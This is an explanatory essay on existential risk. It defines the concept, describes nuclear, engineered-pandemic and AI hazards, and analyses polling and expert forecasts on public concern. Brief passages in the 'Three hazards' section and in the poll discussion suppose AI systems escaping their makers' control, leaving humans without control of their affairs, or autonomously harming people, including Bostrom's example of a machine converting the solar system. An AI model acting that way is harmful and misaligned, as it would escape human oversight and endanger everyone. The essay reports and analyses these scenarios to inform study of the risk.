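# Public concern and specialist responsibility for existential risk

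## What does it mean for concern to be spread out or concentrated?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or unrecoverable collapse. Human-caused examples include nuclear war, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered pandemics, which start with a pathogen people have modified or made. Many people say these risks worry them, but the work of preventing them falls to a much smaller group of researchers, officials, funders and companies that build the technology. In mid-2026, 27% of registered US voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% put AI among their top two issues, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll report from the American online magazine The Argument.

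A gap like that may be a sign of neglect, or it may be an ordinary division of labour in which most people worry a little and a few are paid to act. To decide which, we need to be clear about what counts as an existential risk and what is spread out or concentrated.

### Defining the risks

The academic use of the term "existential risk" goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sorted dangers in *Existential Risks* (2002) by how many people they threaten (one person, a group, everyone) and by whether the victims could recover. A stolen car is a personal and endurable harm, for example, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, and Bostrom's definition covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the lost potential must be permanent, a world war fought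 with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years counts as endurable. Bostrom meant that humanity could eventually recover from such events, not that they are tolerable.

The second half of the definition has caused most of the difficulty, because "potential" depends on what sort of future one thinks humanity ought to have. In a 2022 law, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the US Congress defined existential risk more simply, as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". But Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the thing to avoid must be early extinction. Researchers also disagree about how few survivors would count as extinction. Some set the line at fewer than 5,000 rather than zero,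 as Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) note in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study for the US Department of Homeland Security.

Global catastrophic risk is the wider category, covering harm on a world scale whether or not humanity would recover. In the same law, Congress described it as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". A paper submitted to the UN's disaster-risk office instead set a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, which the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 passed. Cancer kills about 10 million people every year, as Willis and colleagues observe, so the threshold only makes sense for new and sudden events. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, give the loss of a tenth of humanity as a typical standard in the literature, which is roughly eighty times the 10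 million deaths in the UN paper.

Who counts as working on existential risk depends on how the term is defined. A diplomat who spends her career trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan works on a global catastrophic risk, but not an existential one by Bostrom's definition, because he held that such a war would not permanently thwart humanity. A scholar who studies how a worldwide dictatorship might become permanent works on existential risk under Bostrom's definition but not under the American legal one. Somebody planning how the survivors of a collapse could restart farming is harder to classify, because a collapse might or might not lead to extinction later. Claims about how few people work on existential risk therefore vary with the definition, and a narrow one can reduce the field to a few hundred specialists by leaving out most of arms control and public health.

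Estimates of the danger shift in the same way. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in six, and Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction. They propose studying extinction risk separately from the question of which futures are worth having. Defining existential risk as extinction or unrecoverable collapse is a compromise. It includes the permanent collapse that Congress omitted, and it does not require a theory of humanity's potential. However, people living through a collapse might be unable to tell whether it was permanent.

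### Concern, salience, effort and responsibility

Polls, budgets and laws give evidence of different things, which people often confuse when they argue about public neglect. *Concern* is whether people say, when asked, that a risk worries them or is likely. *Salience* is how high they rank it against other issues, for example when they vote. *Effort* is the people and money that go into reducing the risk. *Responsibility* is a legal or assumed duty to prevent a harm, and others can hold whoever has that duty to account.

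Each of these can be spread across a whole population or concentrated in a few people, and you can't infer much about the others from how one is distributed. Fire safety in an ordinary town is a familiar comparison.

| | Spread out | Concentrated | Fire safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Most people say the risk worries them | Only a few people do | Spread out: nearly everyone fears a house fire |
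| Salience | Many voters rank it near the top | A small group votes on it | Low for almost everyone, until a bad fire |
| Effort | Many people give time or money | A few people or funders do nearly all of it | Mixed: everyone pays tax and many fit alarms, but a small crew fights fires |
| Responsibility | Many people hold a share of the duty | One office or person holds it | Concentrated: the fire service, landlords and inspectors have definite duties |

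Low public salience is not in itself evidence that a risk is being neglected. Nearly everyone is afraid of house fires, yet the issue rarely decides elections. This doesn't mean a town is neglecting fire, because it has a fire service with a budget and a chief who can lose the job. Low salience becomes worrying when little is also being done about the risk, or when nobody would have to answer for a failure.

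The people working on a danger, or paying for that work, are also not always the people responsible for it. A philanthropist can pay for most of the research on a danger and stop next year without breaking a promise, while an official can have a duty but no staff to carry it out. The 2022 American law is a fair example. As the U.S. Code records, Congress told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, and it listed sixteen sets of officials for them to work with, from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the administrator of NASA. The department and the emergency agency asked RAND, a non-profit research organisation, to do the assessment through a research centre it runs for the government. The project team that Willis and colleagues list included two researchers on nuclear war, two on pandemics,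 two on AI and seven more on themes common to all the hazards.

Congress gave much of the executive branch the task of assessing and reporting on these dangers, but for nuclear war, pandemics and AI, the work went to two people for each risk and some shared colleagues. This was only one contract, so it doesn't measure everything the US government does about them, and the duty to assess and report was much weaker than a duty to prevent.

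### Three hazards

Only nine governments have the means to wage a nuclear war: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, including about 9,745 in military stockpiles for potential use, of which 4,012 were deployed. The list is short partly because, as Bostrom pointed out in 2002, making the weapons takes rare radioactive material and large plants that outsiders can easily identify. Even fewer states may be able to wage a war big enough to threaten the human species. The United States and Russia own roughly 83% of the warheads, according to TRT World's *Nuclear warhead deployments on the rise* (2026), though China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country.

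Nuclear war has only a partial precedent. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, but no two nuclear powers have exchanged nuclear strikes. Scientists understand the weapons' direct effects well and their indirect effects less well. Willis and colleagues estimate that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, and they think ecological damage could even cause extinction. Nuclear war is the best studied of the three hazards, but the estimates they found of its probability this century range from negligible to more than 80%.

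Nobody knows how many actors could cause an engineered pandemic, whereas only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom named "a tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" as possible culprits, but also people with no bad intentions, citing Australian researchers who accidentally made a far deadlier mouse virus while working on pest control. The source could be a state programme, a small group, or an accident at an ordinary laboratory. The number of possible actors may well grow, since the same biology yields vaccines and cures and there are good reasons to keep teaching it. History gives some guidance about pandemics in general, some of which have killed more than 10 million people, but nobody has shown that an engineered pathogen caused one. Willis and colleagues accordingly find strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, but little evidence for judging the risk from a laboratory accident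 or a deliberately engineered pathogen.

With AI, the number of actors depends on the route to catastrophe. If the danger is building a system that its makers cannot control, the actors are the handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. In Bostrom's early version of this worry, a superintelligent machine has a badly chosen goal. Somebody sets it a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to solve it. The actors include every government, firm and criminal with access to a capable model if the danger is what people do with AI.

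Willis and colleagues describe both routes in their assessment. AI could amplify the risks of nuclear war and pandemics, in which case it is not really a separate hazard. It could also destabilise institutions or leave humans without control over their own affairs. Some of this could happen slowly, as AI spreads through critical infrastructure, and the catastrophe might then have no clear starting date. No world-scale AI catastrophe has happened before, and in 2024 the same researchers found little empirical evidence on the likelihood or consequences of one, and little rigorous modelling to use instead.

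### The 2023 statement on AI

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't estimate how likely extinction is or propose what to do, so people who disagreed on both could sign it. The center said its aims included making AI's most severe risks easier to discuss and creating common knowledge of experts' concern. Common knowledge here means that many experts share a worry, and each knows that the others share it and that the others know this too.

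Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed the AI extinction statement. So did the heads of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic) and researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Meta's leaders had not signed. Some signatories came from older fields, including Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology.

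The center's headline for that press release went further than the signatories had, because it put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". That is a claim about the size of the risk, whereas the signatories had endorsed a claim about its priority. Someone can think that two dangers deserve similar attention and still believe that one is much more likely. In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, drew a different parallel, with the conversations nuclear scientists were having before anyone had built an atomic bomb. He was in effect conceding the lack of a precedent and treating it as a reason to start early.

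The statement shows concern among people who know the technology, but it did not commit them to any effort or give them any duty. Several signatories also ran the companies whose products they were warning about. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and a critic of the industry, objected to hearing this warning from people who had put billions of dollars into those companies.

Pollsters later used the sentence as a survey question. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it, and in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the two figures. Although the word "priority" suggests salience, the 70% measures concern, because nobody asked the voters which other issue should become less of a priority.

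## How worried is the public?

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens how concerned they were that each of nine things would end the human race. Of those polled, 66% were very or somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, 66% about a world war, 53% about a pandemic, 52% about climate change and 46% about AI. The poll is old, but it is still a good baseline because the same people answered the same question about each hazard in the same week.

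Even for the causes at the bottom of the list, a quarter of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion wiping out humanity, and 31% about a worldwide inability to have children. One in ten were concerned about all nine causes. People evidently readily say they are "somewhat concerned", so the share who were "very concerned", which was 18% for AI, probably deserves more weight.

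Before naming any causes, YouGov also asked how concerned people were about the human race ending, and only 43% were concerned. Taken literally, this contradicts the 66% who were concerned about nuclear weapons, because anyone who worries that nuclear weapons will end humanity must also worry that humanity will end. YouGov attributes the mismatch to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more probable than the broader category it belongs to. Some of the concern that polls measure seems to come from showing people a list of causes.

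YouGov asked about "a pandemic" without specifying its origin, so people who feared another Covid and people who feared a pathogen made in a laboratory gave the same answer. The later polls on pandemics have the same defect. A poll that asked specifically about engineered pandemics might well find more people worried, although logically it should find fewer. This is because of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific scenario to be more likely than the general one that includes it.

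### Nuclear war and pandemics since 2023

Fear of nuclear war has stayed high. When YouGov polled 1,148 US adult citizens between 30 October and 2 November 2025, 65% were very or somewhat concerned about personally experiencing a nuclear war, down from 69% in March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine. In the same poll, 46% thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, and 44% expected terrorists or criminals to use a nuclear weapon in the country in that time. Yet 52% had never considered what they would do in a nuclear attack.

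These questions are about living through a nuclear war or dying in one, not about extinction. By the definitions used so far, they measure concern about a global catastrophic risk. Someone could answer yes to both and still feel sure that humanity would recover.

The public's concern is also based on rather patchy knowledge. In July 2026 YouGov (2026) asked 1,559 US adult citizens which countries have nuclear weapons. 77% correctly named their own, but only 33% named France. In the same poll, 82% were concerned about Iran possessing nuclear weapons, almost as many as the 85% who were concerned about North Korea, although North Korea has them and Iran is not among the nine nuclear-armed states.

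There is much less recent polling on pandemics as a threat to humanity. The best figures come from a question YouGov put to Americans twice in 2025, asking them to pick up to three causes most likely to make humans extinct. In August, 55% of 1,128 adult citizens picked nuclear war, 26% a pandemic and 16% "robots / artificial intelligence", according to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Six weeks later, the figures among 1,101 people were 51%, 26% and 12%, according to YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025). The small drop for AI could easily be sampling error. Climate change came second both times, and more people picked a meteor or asteroid than AI.

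In the August poll, nearly equal shares of Democrats (56%) and Republicans (55%) picked nuclear war. The gap was wider on pandemics, which 35% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans picked, and far wider still on climate change.

### AI in 2026

By September 2026, AI company executives and researchers were publicly warning that the technology could kill everyone, and that month YouGov repeated its poll question about AI causing human extinction. Almost all of the change since 2023 was among liberals. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

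Other pollsters used stronger or weaker wording. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 US adults online for the news outlet Politico on 13–15 September and asked how large the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

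Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a higher number at the end of the month. In that poll, 38% of US adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing it. So most Americans worry more about misuse than about a machine that escapes control, though many hold both fears. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), CBS News' account of a poll published on 18 September, also reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

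Another survey came out in October, but researchers at Chapman University in California collected the answers in the spring, so it doesn't show how the September warnings affected public opinion. This annual survey of American fears included AI for the first time, and 51.9% of just over 1,200 people said they feared AI harming the political process, as reported in Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* (2026). The same percentage feared another world war, while the most common fear was corrupt government officials, at 61.1%.

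The AI fears in Chapman's top ten were about politics and the economy, and someone can have both without worrying about extinction. In Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), a reporter who had gone through the survey data said that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. In 2023, YouGov had found the opposite about extinction, with 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often concerned, compared with 37% of those who never did. Regular users may have become more relaxed as the tools became ordinary. Alternatively, using a chatbot every day may make a stolen election seem less likely and a superhuman machine more likely.

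### How the question changes the answer

In polls taken between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans worried about an AI catastrophe ranged from 12% to 73%, mostly because pollsters asked different questions.

| What people had to say about AI | Poll | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are concerned it will end the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 1,000 US adult citizens | 46% |
| It could threaten civilization | Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | US adults | 61% |
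| It is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, September 2025 | 1,101 US adult citizens | 12% |
| They are extremely or very concerned it will take control of humans | Fox News, February–March 2026 | 1,004 registered voters | 52% |
| There is at least a moderate risk of it destroying humanity | Politico/Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | 63% |
| They are concerned it could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | 73% |

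The polls in the table asked different questions, so the gap between the 46% at the top and the 73% at the bottom doesn't show that fear of AI has soared. "Could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end of". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can honestly be concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival while denying that extinction is likely. The polls also differ in whom they sampled (adults, citizens or registered voters) and in what they asked beforehand. In 2023, YouGov and Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) had figures 15 points apart, even though only a few weeks separated them.

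The 2026 numbers are closer if we count only the firmer answers. Quinnipiac found that 38% were "very concerned", and Public First found that 37% saw a significant risk or near-certainty. The questions differ, but an estimate that somewhat more than a third of Americans take the danger seriously seems easier to defend than either 12% or 73%.

The low figures come from questions that limit how many hazards people can choose. When YouGov asks people to pick up to three causes of extinction, anyone who thinks AI is the fourth most likely is not counted among those who chose it, however frightened they are. Questions about concern have no such limit, so people can say they are worried about everything on the list. The 46% in 2023 and the 12% in 2025 could therefore both be accurate even if public opinion had not changed.

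Few people mentioned AI, too, when researchers asked British adults to name, without prompting, the three factors most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. Nine percent did, about the same as for natural disasters, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. Unprompted answers depend on what comes to mind in the moment, so they are some indication of how present the danger is in people's thinking, but poor evidence that the other 91% are unconcerned.

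Smaller changes to the question have made little difference. YouGov asked its AI question twice in April 2023. The first time, 20,810 adults answered it straight after questions about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a letter from technology leaders warning of "profound risks". Critics complained that this primed people to be afraid. YouGov then moved those items, offered eight other causes of extinction, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. Both times, 46% were concerned. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without mentioning AI, 41% of Americans were concerned.

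The same 2023 polls measured support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it mentioned the technology leaders' letter, and 60% when it also gave the critics' side. YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect, but each version went to only about a third of 1,000 people, so the test could have missed a difference of several points. In the earlier poll, less than a month before, the version with the letter had drawn 69%. That eight-point difference for the same wording is larger than the gap between any two of the wordings. The public mood soon after the letter's release or the order of the questions may explain it.

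Poll trends are only meaningful when a pollster repeats a question. Besides YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives, the longest series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks Americans whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. Tynes reports in *Young Americans grow more wary of AI as job fears rise* that the share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 31% to 55%. Pew's question covers everything from job losses to deepfakes, so the results show that unease about AI has grown, but not whether fear of extinction has.

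### Is fear of AI a partisan matter?

YouGov's repeat poll suggests that concern about AI extinction is becoming a liberal cause, as do some of the other September polls. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters.

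That last gap is fairly small. *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), from the conservative American outlet The Blaze, gives a finer breakdown. Among both Harris and Trump voters, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. The two groups differed mainly in the share who saw a "significant" risk, which was 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters.

Half a year earlier, the pattern was reversed. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* surveyed 1,004 registered voters between 28 February and 2 March 2026 and found that 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The share was higher among Republicans (58%) and very conservative voters (63%). In August 2025, too, slightly more Republicans than Democrats had put AI among the most likely causes of extinction (18% and 12%).

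This has at least two possible explanations. Liberals may have overtaken conservatives during 2026, as Trump dismissed the warnings and the subject became partisan. Or conservatives may react more strongly to the idea of being controlled than of dying out, in which case more of them would express concern in response to the Fox wording in any month. The first explanation fits YouGov's figures, where liberals' views changed and conservatives' did not. But Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to worry about "a technology" ending humanity (46% and 37%), which suggests that the exact wording matters too. Repeating the Fox question after September would help test these explanations.

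### Trust, safety rules and a pause

About three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 45% had no trust in them, 29% had "not so much", and 3% had a lot. Yet about half the people in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

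Nuclear weapons are a parallel case. In the United States, the president makes the final decision on using them. A February poll of 1,133 people by AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, found that 59% trusted Trump only a little or not at all to make the right decisions about using nuclear weapons. This distrust is far more partisan than most opinions in this section. In YouGov's autumn 2025 poll, 88% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans lacked confidence in Trump's nuclear decisions. In September 2016, 27% of Republicans lacked confidence in them.

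Most people want outside checks on those who control nuclear weapons and AI. On nuclear weapons, 42% told YouGov that Congress should always have to approve their use, and another 34% would require approval except when the president is retaliating against a nuclear attack. Only 11% thought the president should always be free to act alone. On AI, 86% in the Quinnipiac poll supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 US adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans held this view, though the parties may differ over how dangerous AI is.

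It is easy to get 86% support for "safety standards", because the phrase doesn't specify who would write them or what they would forbid. Fewer people support pausing or stopping development. In the Politico poll, 48% said that AI is "good enough" already and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% preferred to continue for the benefits. When Quinnipiac offered a range of options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News similarly summarized its own poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

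Fear of AI and support for a pause are separate opinions, so one shouldn't be used to measure the other. At least 15% of the Politico sample saw a moderate or greater risk to humanity but did not choose a pause. Some may doubt that a pause would work, think the benefits justify the risk, or worry about who would get ahead in the meantime. YouGov's 57% in 2023 and Politico's 48% in 2026 don't show that support for a pause has fallen, because the questions differed. YouGov asked about a six-month pause on "some kinds" of AI, whereas the Politico question had no time limit and set a pause against the benefits of advanced AI.

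### Other countries

Opinion in Britain was much the same in September 2026. The polling firm Opinium found that 69% of UK adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. It also found that 37% wanted a pause on the most powerful systems until there are stronger safeguards, and another 18% wanted development to stop altogether. Almost one in four said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity, though nearly all of them had cut down rather than stopped. This is one of the few signs in any of these polls that people have changed their behaviour, and it is self-reported.

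Researchers know much less about public concern outside North America and Europe. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of existing surveys by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concentrates on those two regions and warns against generalising from them. The large international surveys cover more countries, but they tend to ask about AI's general effects, so they don't measure how many Nigerians or Indians fear extinction.

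Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, combining Pew's American data with a survey of 28,333 adults elsewhere. Interviewers spoke to those adults between January and April 2025, by phone in richer countries such as Japan and South Korea and face to face in others, including India and Indonesia. People in the United States, Italy, Australia and Brazil were the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to the technology news site Futurism. No more than 30% of people in any country described themselves as more excited than concerned.

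Public First found more varied views when it asked over 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. Zhang and Johnson, in *AI becomes a top global concern*, report that respondents in the United States and Canada were the most negative, followed by those in France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigerians were the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Many respondents across the survey still described scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety.

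Brazil is thus among the most worried countries in one survey and among the most hopeful in the other. The two results are compatible, since a person can be nervous about AI in daily life and still expect it to make the country richer. Zhang and Johnson connect the optimism in developing countries with hopes for economic growth. Similarly, Italy was near the top of Pew's list for concern, but when YouGov polled nine Western countries, Western Europeans, including Italians, were less negative about AI than people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. International rankings depend on question wording at least as much as the American figures do, and translation may add to the problem. Still, American fear of AI looks unusually strong, since the United States is on the pessimistic side in all three surveys.

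### People who expect the world to end

Some Americans who tell pollsters that humanity is in danger believe it for reasons that have little to do with weapons or computers. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, the psychologists Billet, White and colleagues (2026) estimate that one-third of Americans expect the world to end within their lifetime. They ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, and then a main study of 1,409 people whose design they had registered in advance. The participants included Catholics, Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

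People mean different things by "the end of the world". Billet explained in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or even its transformation into a utopia. Polls that ask narrower questions find smaller shares. In YouGov's poll of September 2025, 14% expected the end of the world predicted in the Book of Revelation to come in their lifetime, including 21% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats. A further 32% expected it after their death. In a Pew Research Center survey, 19% of Black, 14% of Hispanic and 8% of White Americans thought the second coming of Jesus was likely within their lifetime. When YouGov asked in 2023 about the end of the human race, without mentioning religion, 18% thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years.

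These beliefs affect what people are prepared to do about a risk, so people who report similar concern in a poll can hold opposite views about preventing it. Billet and his colleagues showed participants a list of global risks, including nuclear war, a pandemic and AI. People who thought the end was near judged such risks more severe, feared them more and were more willing to support action against them that required sacrifices. People who thought the end was in God's hands, as the fulfilment of a prophecy, were less willing to make those sacrifices.

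YouGov's 2023 poll also suggests that a fair number of Americans expect that God may end the world and are not especially worried about it. An act of God ranked third among likely causes of extinction, with 62% calling it at least somewhat likely, but only 42% were concerned about it. In the 2025 poll, 9% said that thinking about the end of the world made them feel excited, and another 22% were as excited as they were scared.

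## Do specialists worry more than the public?

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, argues that rare global catastrophes worry experts more than the public. He accepts that dangers people have lived through tend to frighten the public more than experts.

If he is right, we should expect the public to be calmer than the specialists, and that calm is no evidence that the specialists are exaggerating. But the 2026 polls count against his view, since roughly three in four Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

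### The tragedy of the uncommons

Wiener's title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource each have a reason to take too much of it. Fishing crews can empty a sea even though none of them wants to. Societies often avoid that outcome because the damage is gradual. As catches shrink and prices rise, the crews have time to agree on quotas. In a 2005 review of books by Richard Posner and Jared Diamond, Wiener cited the US Clean Air Act and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, as cases where collective action worked. An attack with an engineered pathogen might come with no such warning and leave nobody to learn from it.

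Wiener blames the neglect of these events on what he calls the unavailability heuristic, mass numbing and underdeterrence. Unavailability matters because people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can think of an example, so an event with no examples seems less likely than it is. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, cites research on a milder case, in which flood plain managers seemed to worry only about losses up to the level of floods they had recently experienced. Mass numbing means that people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. Underdeterrence means that the threat of punishment is too weak. A court can make a factory owner pay for a chemical spill, but no company could compensate billions of people, and the courts might not survive the disaster.

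Only unavailability gives a clear reason for experts and the public to differ, because experts can use models and historical records where other people rely on memory. Numbing could affect experts as much as anyone else. Underdeterrence helps explain why people who create a danger take too little care, but it doesn't predict who will worry about the danger.

Wiener acknowledged in the 2005 review that there is also evidence pointing the other way. Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and other psychologists had found that people sometimes neglect routine risks and overstate rare, dreaded ones. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) likewise argue in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that people overreact to dangers that stir strong emotions. People should tend to underrate the risk of human extinction because it has no precedent, but also to overrate it because it is about as dreadful as an event can be. We can't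 tell from psychology alone which effect is stronger, so we need surveys.

Wiener's case for precaution doesn't depend on whether specialists worry more than the public. He thinks the best reason to act in advance, ahead of uncertainty, is that humanity cannot learn from experience of such a catastrophe. He also warns that precautions carry their own risks. For example, trying to deflect an asteroid could break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth.

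### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to find out how likely specialists think these catastrophes are. About half of the 169 participants were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons or existential risk in general, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that participants made forecasts over four stages and wrote out reasons meant to improve other people's forecasts. The organisers offered money for accuracy and for persuading others.

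The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the medians were 20% and 9%.

Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, from nuclear war at 0.074% and from engineered pathogens at 0.01%. The experts' median was roughly 3% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear war. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, quote the 3% as the estimate of the tournament's forecasters, although half of those forecasters were superforecasters, whose median was about an eighth of that.

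The organisers report that, in percentage points, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The ratios were almost the same, with the experts' estimate about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. These participants may be more inclined to expect catastrophe, whatever the cause, or they may share a belief that civilisation is fragile. Either would explain the pattern better than special knowledge of AI does.

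Few participants, even the most active, changed their minds during the tournament, perhaps partly because of its format. One participant later recalled a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and feedback that took more than a week to arrive. But if the experts had simply known facts that the superforecasters lacked, four months of paid argument should have narrowed the gap between the two groups more than it did.

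### Nuclear war

Wiener's prediction is least accurate for nuclear war. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked experts, superforecasters and members of the American public for the probability that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median was 5% among 110 experts on nuclear policy, 1% among 41 superforecasters and 10% among the public.

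The public sample was not representative. The researchers had originally recruited these people through Facebook advertisements aimed at users interested in global news and geopolitics, who may worry about war more than most. The public participants also took a shortened version of the survey, for $20 a part, while the median expert spent about seven and a half hours on the full one. A quick guess of 10% may mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

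Still, an older comparison doesn't support Wiener either. In 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 11 nuclear experts and 23 non-experts how likely it was that anyone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years. Williams and colleagues report that the median answer was 29% among experts and 30% among non-experts. The samples were tiny, but they give no sign that experts were more worried.

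Nuclear war may not be much of an "uncommons" risk. People have seen photographs of Hiroshima, and Russia's war in Ukraine has kept the subject in the news, which could be enough to make a nuclear war easy to imagine. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall (2022) argues that psychological biases lead people to pay the threat less attention than it deserves, but also notes that Americans and Russians consider nuclear war surprisingly likely. People can expect something bad to happen and still seldom think about it. Wiener may therefore be right that the public neglects nuclear war but wrong that it underestimates the danger.

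None of these questions was about extinction, and the order might change if they were. The tournament's experts thought there was an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, about fifteen times their estimate for extinction by nuclear war. Members of the public may distinguish less sharply between these outcomes, in which case their estimate for extinction would be even further above the experts'.

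### Engineered pandemics

An engineered pandemic, which has no known precedent, should be one of the best cases for Wiener's theory. In his 2005 review, he mentioned a bioterrorism attack with a new pathogen as one of the catastrophes that might come without warning. But the evidence is weakest for this risk, because pollsters ask the public about pandemics of any origin and don't ask for probabilities.

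In YouGov's September 2025 poll, about twice as many Americans picked nuclear war as a pandemic among the most likely causes of extinction. Superforecasters also rated nuclear war a greater risk than engineered pathogens, by a factor of about seven. But Toby Ord considers an engineered pandemic about thirty times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. So the public underrates pandemics relative to nuclear war if Ord is right, but not if the superforecasters are.

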